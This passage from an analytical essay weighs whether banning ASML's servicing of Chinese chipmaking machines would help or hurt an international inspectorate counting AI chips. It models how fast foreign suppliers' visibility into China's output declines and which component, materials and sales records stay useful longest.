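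Supporters of a ban can reply that servicing helps build the chipmaking capacity they worry about. ASML's machines print every advanced chip China makes, including Huawei's, so each repair lets China make more AI chips that an inspectorate would have to find. Foreign engineers may also pass on skills. Patel and colleagues say Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT some of its production processes. Chinese factories already use outside engineers and grey-market parts, so they are learning to manage without ASML even while it is allowed to help.

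Both sides have a point, and the balance depends on how much a ban would reduce output. Suppose that with servicing, China makes 1.5 million AI chips a year and an inspectorate can estimate the number to within 10%, or 150,000 chips. Suppose that a ban cuts output to a million, but the estimate is then good only to within 30%, or 300,000 chips. (The percentages are invented.) The ban leaves China with half a million fewer chips but doubles the uncertainty. A government that mainly wants to slow China down would choose the ban, while an inspectorate would probably prefer servicing.

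ASML's case also depends on somebody using the information. There is no inspectorate to read its service logs, and the company says it doesn't report on its customers to Washington. If no agreement is likely for ten years, the logs are a weak reason to keep repairing the machines.

### How soon could the foreign-serviced share fall below half?

Suppose that machines serviced by foreign companies account for 90% of China's relevant output, such as wafers for advanced chips, and domestic machines for the other 10%. If the first group's output stays constant and the second's grows by a fraction g each year, the two are equal after t years, when

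10 × (1 + g)ᵗ = 90

The domestic machines have to grow ninefold. At 50% a year, that takes 5.4 years.

The 90% figure, the growth rates and the constant foreign-serviced output are all assumptions. The table varies the last two. In its final column, Chinese engineers take over servicing 10% of the remaining foreign-serviced output each year, and this output then counts as unseen.

| Growth of domestic machines' output | Foreign-serviced output stays constant | Foreign-serviced output grows 10% a year | Chinese engineers take over 10% a year |
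|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 12.1 years | 25.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% a year | 5.4 years | 7.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 100% a year | 3.2 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |

When domestic machines spread slowly, local maintenance reduces what Western suppliers can see far more than the new machines do. At 20% growth in domestic machines, local maintenance cuts the time that suppliers keep their visibility from 12 years to four and a half. A fully effective service ban would cut it to zero, because foreign companies would stop servicing the machines at once.

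The starting share matters too. If foreign-serviced machines accounted for 99% of output, growth of 50% a year would take 11.3 years to bring them down to half. That starting share may be closer to the truth for lithography. On the lower of the two reported plans, China might have 25 domestic immersion machines at the end of 2027. If that number then doubled every year, it would match ASML's 343 in late 2031. If China instead kept adding 20 a year, it would reach 343 in late 2043. Low and colleagues' forecast of the mid-2030s falls between those dates.

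China will probably replace Western etching and deposition tools much sooner than lithography tools, since Chinese firms already make over 40% of etching and deposition sales. An inspectorate that used Western etching and deposition suppliers' records to check ASML's would therefore lose that check years before it lost ASML's records.

If foreign companies' output stayed constant while their share fell to half, they would still see as many machines as before. But the machines they couldn't see would be producing as much as all the foreign-serviced ones did at the start.

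### What stays visible longest

A country can assemble its own lithography machine long before it can make every part. Yuliangsheng's prototypes still use foreign components, particularly lenses and light sources. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for DUV light sources. Delays in producing Chinese replacements for other imported parts are holding back output in 2026. For the next few years, an inspectorate could therefore learn something about China's new machines from the foreign companies that supply their components. If Gigaphoton supplied 12 light sources and Aishengna declared five machines, inspectors could ask about the other seven light sources, which might be spares.

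Materials could help for a similar reason. Japanese firms make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a factory applies to wafers before printing them. Each layer needs a fresh coat, and photoresist typically keeps for only months, so a factory can't stockpile a decade's supply. Inspectors could use deliveries to roughly estimate how much a factory was printing, even if every machine in it were Chinese. But they couldn't use them to tell whether the factory was making AI chips or phone chips, and China is trying to replace these materials as well.

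Sales records will stay useful longest, because China cannot change what foreign companies have already delivered. ASML can list the immersion machines it shipped, and TSMC can say how many processors it made for Sophgo. Samsung can identify the buyers of the HBM stacks it sold to China, which Patel and colleagues put at 11.4 million, including seven million in the last month before US controls took effect.

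These records would give an inspectorate part of the opening stock it needs to balance a country's account. But they go out of date at different speeds. Huawei has nearly used up its foreign HBM, and the chips made with it may be worth little in five years. Most lithography machines run for decades, so ASML's list of deliveries should still be useful in the 2030s.

An agreement reached soon could make better use of what Western suppliers know than a later one. While ASML still services most of its machines in China, its engineers could help inspectors find each one, mark it and record its upgrades. After that, inspectors could check the marks themselves, and it would matter less who did the repairs. China would also have only a few dozen Chinese-made immersion machines to declare, and inspectors could visit them all. If the agreement came in 2035, inspectors might have to find several hundred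 Chinese-made machines whose sales no foreign company had recorded, as well as ASML machines that its engineers hadn't seen for years.

Beijing may see this as a reason to delay an agreement, since foreign companies will know less about China's factories each year. But while it waits, China has no right to inspect any of the roughly 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will produce in 2026.
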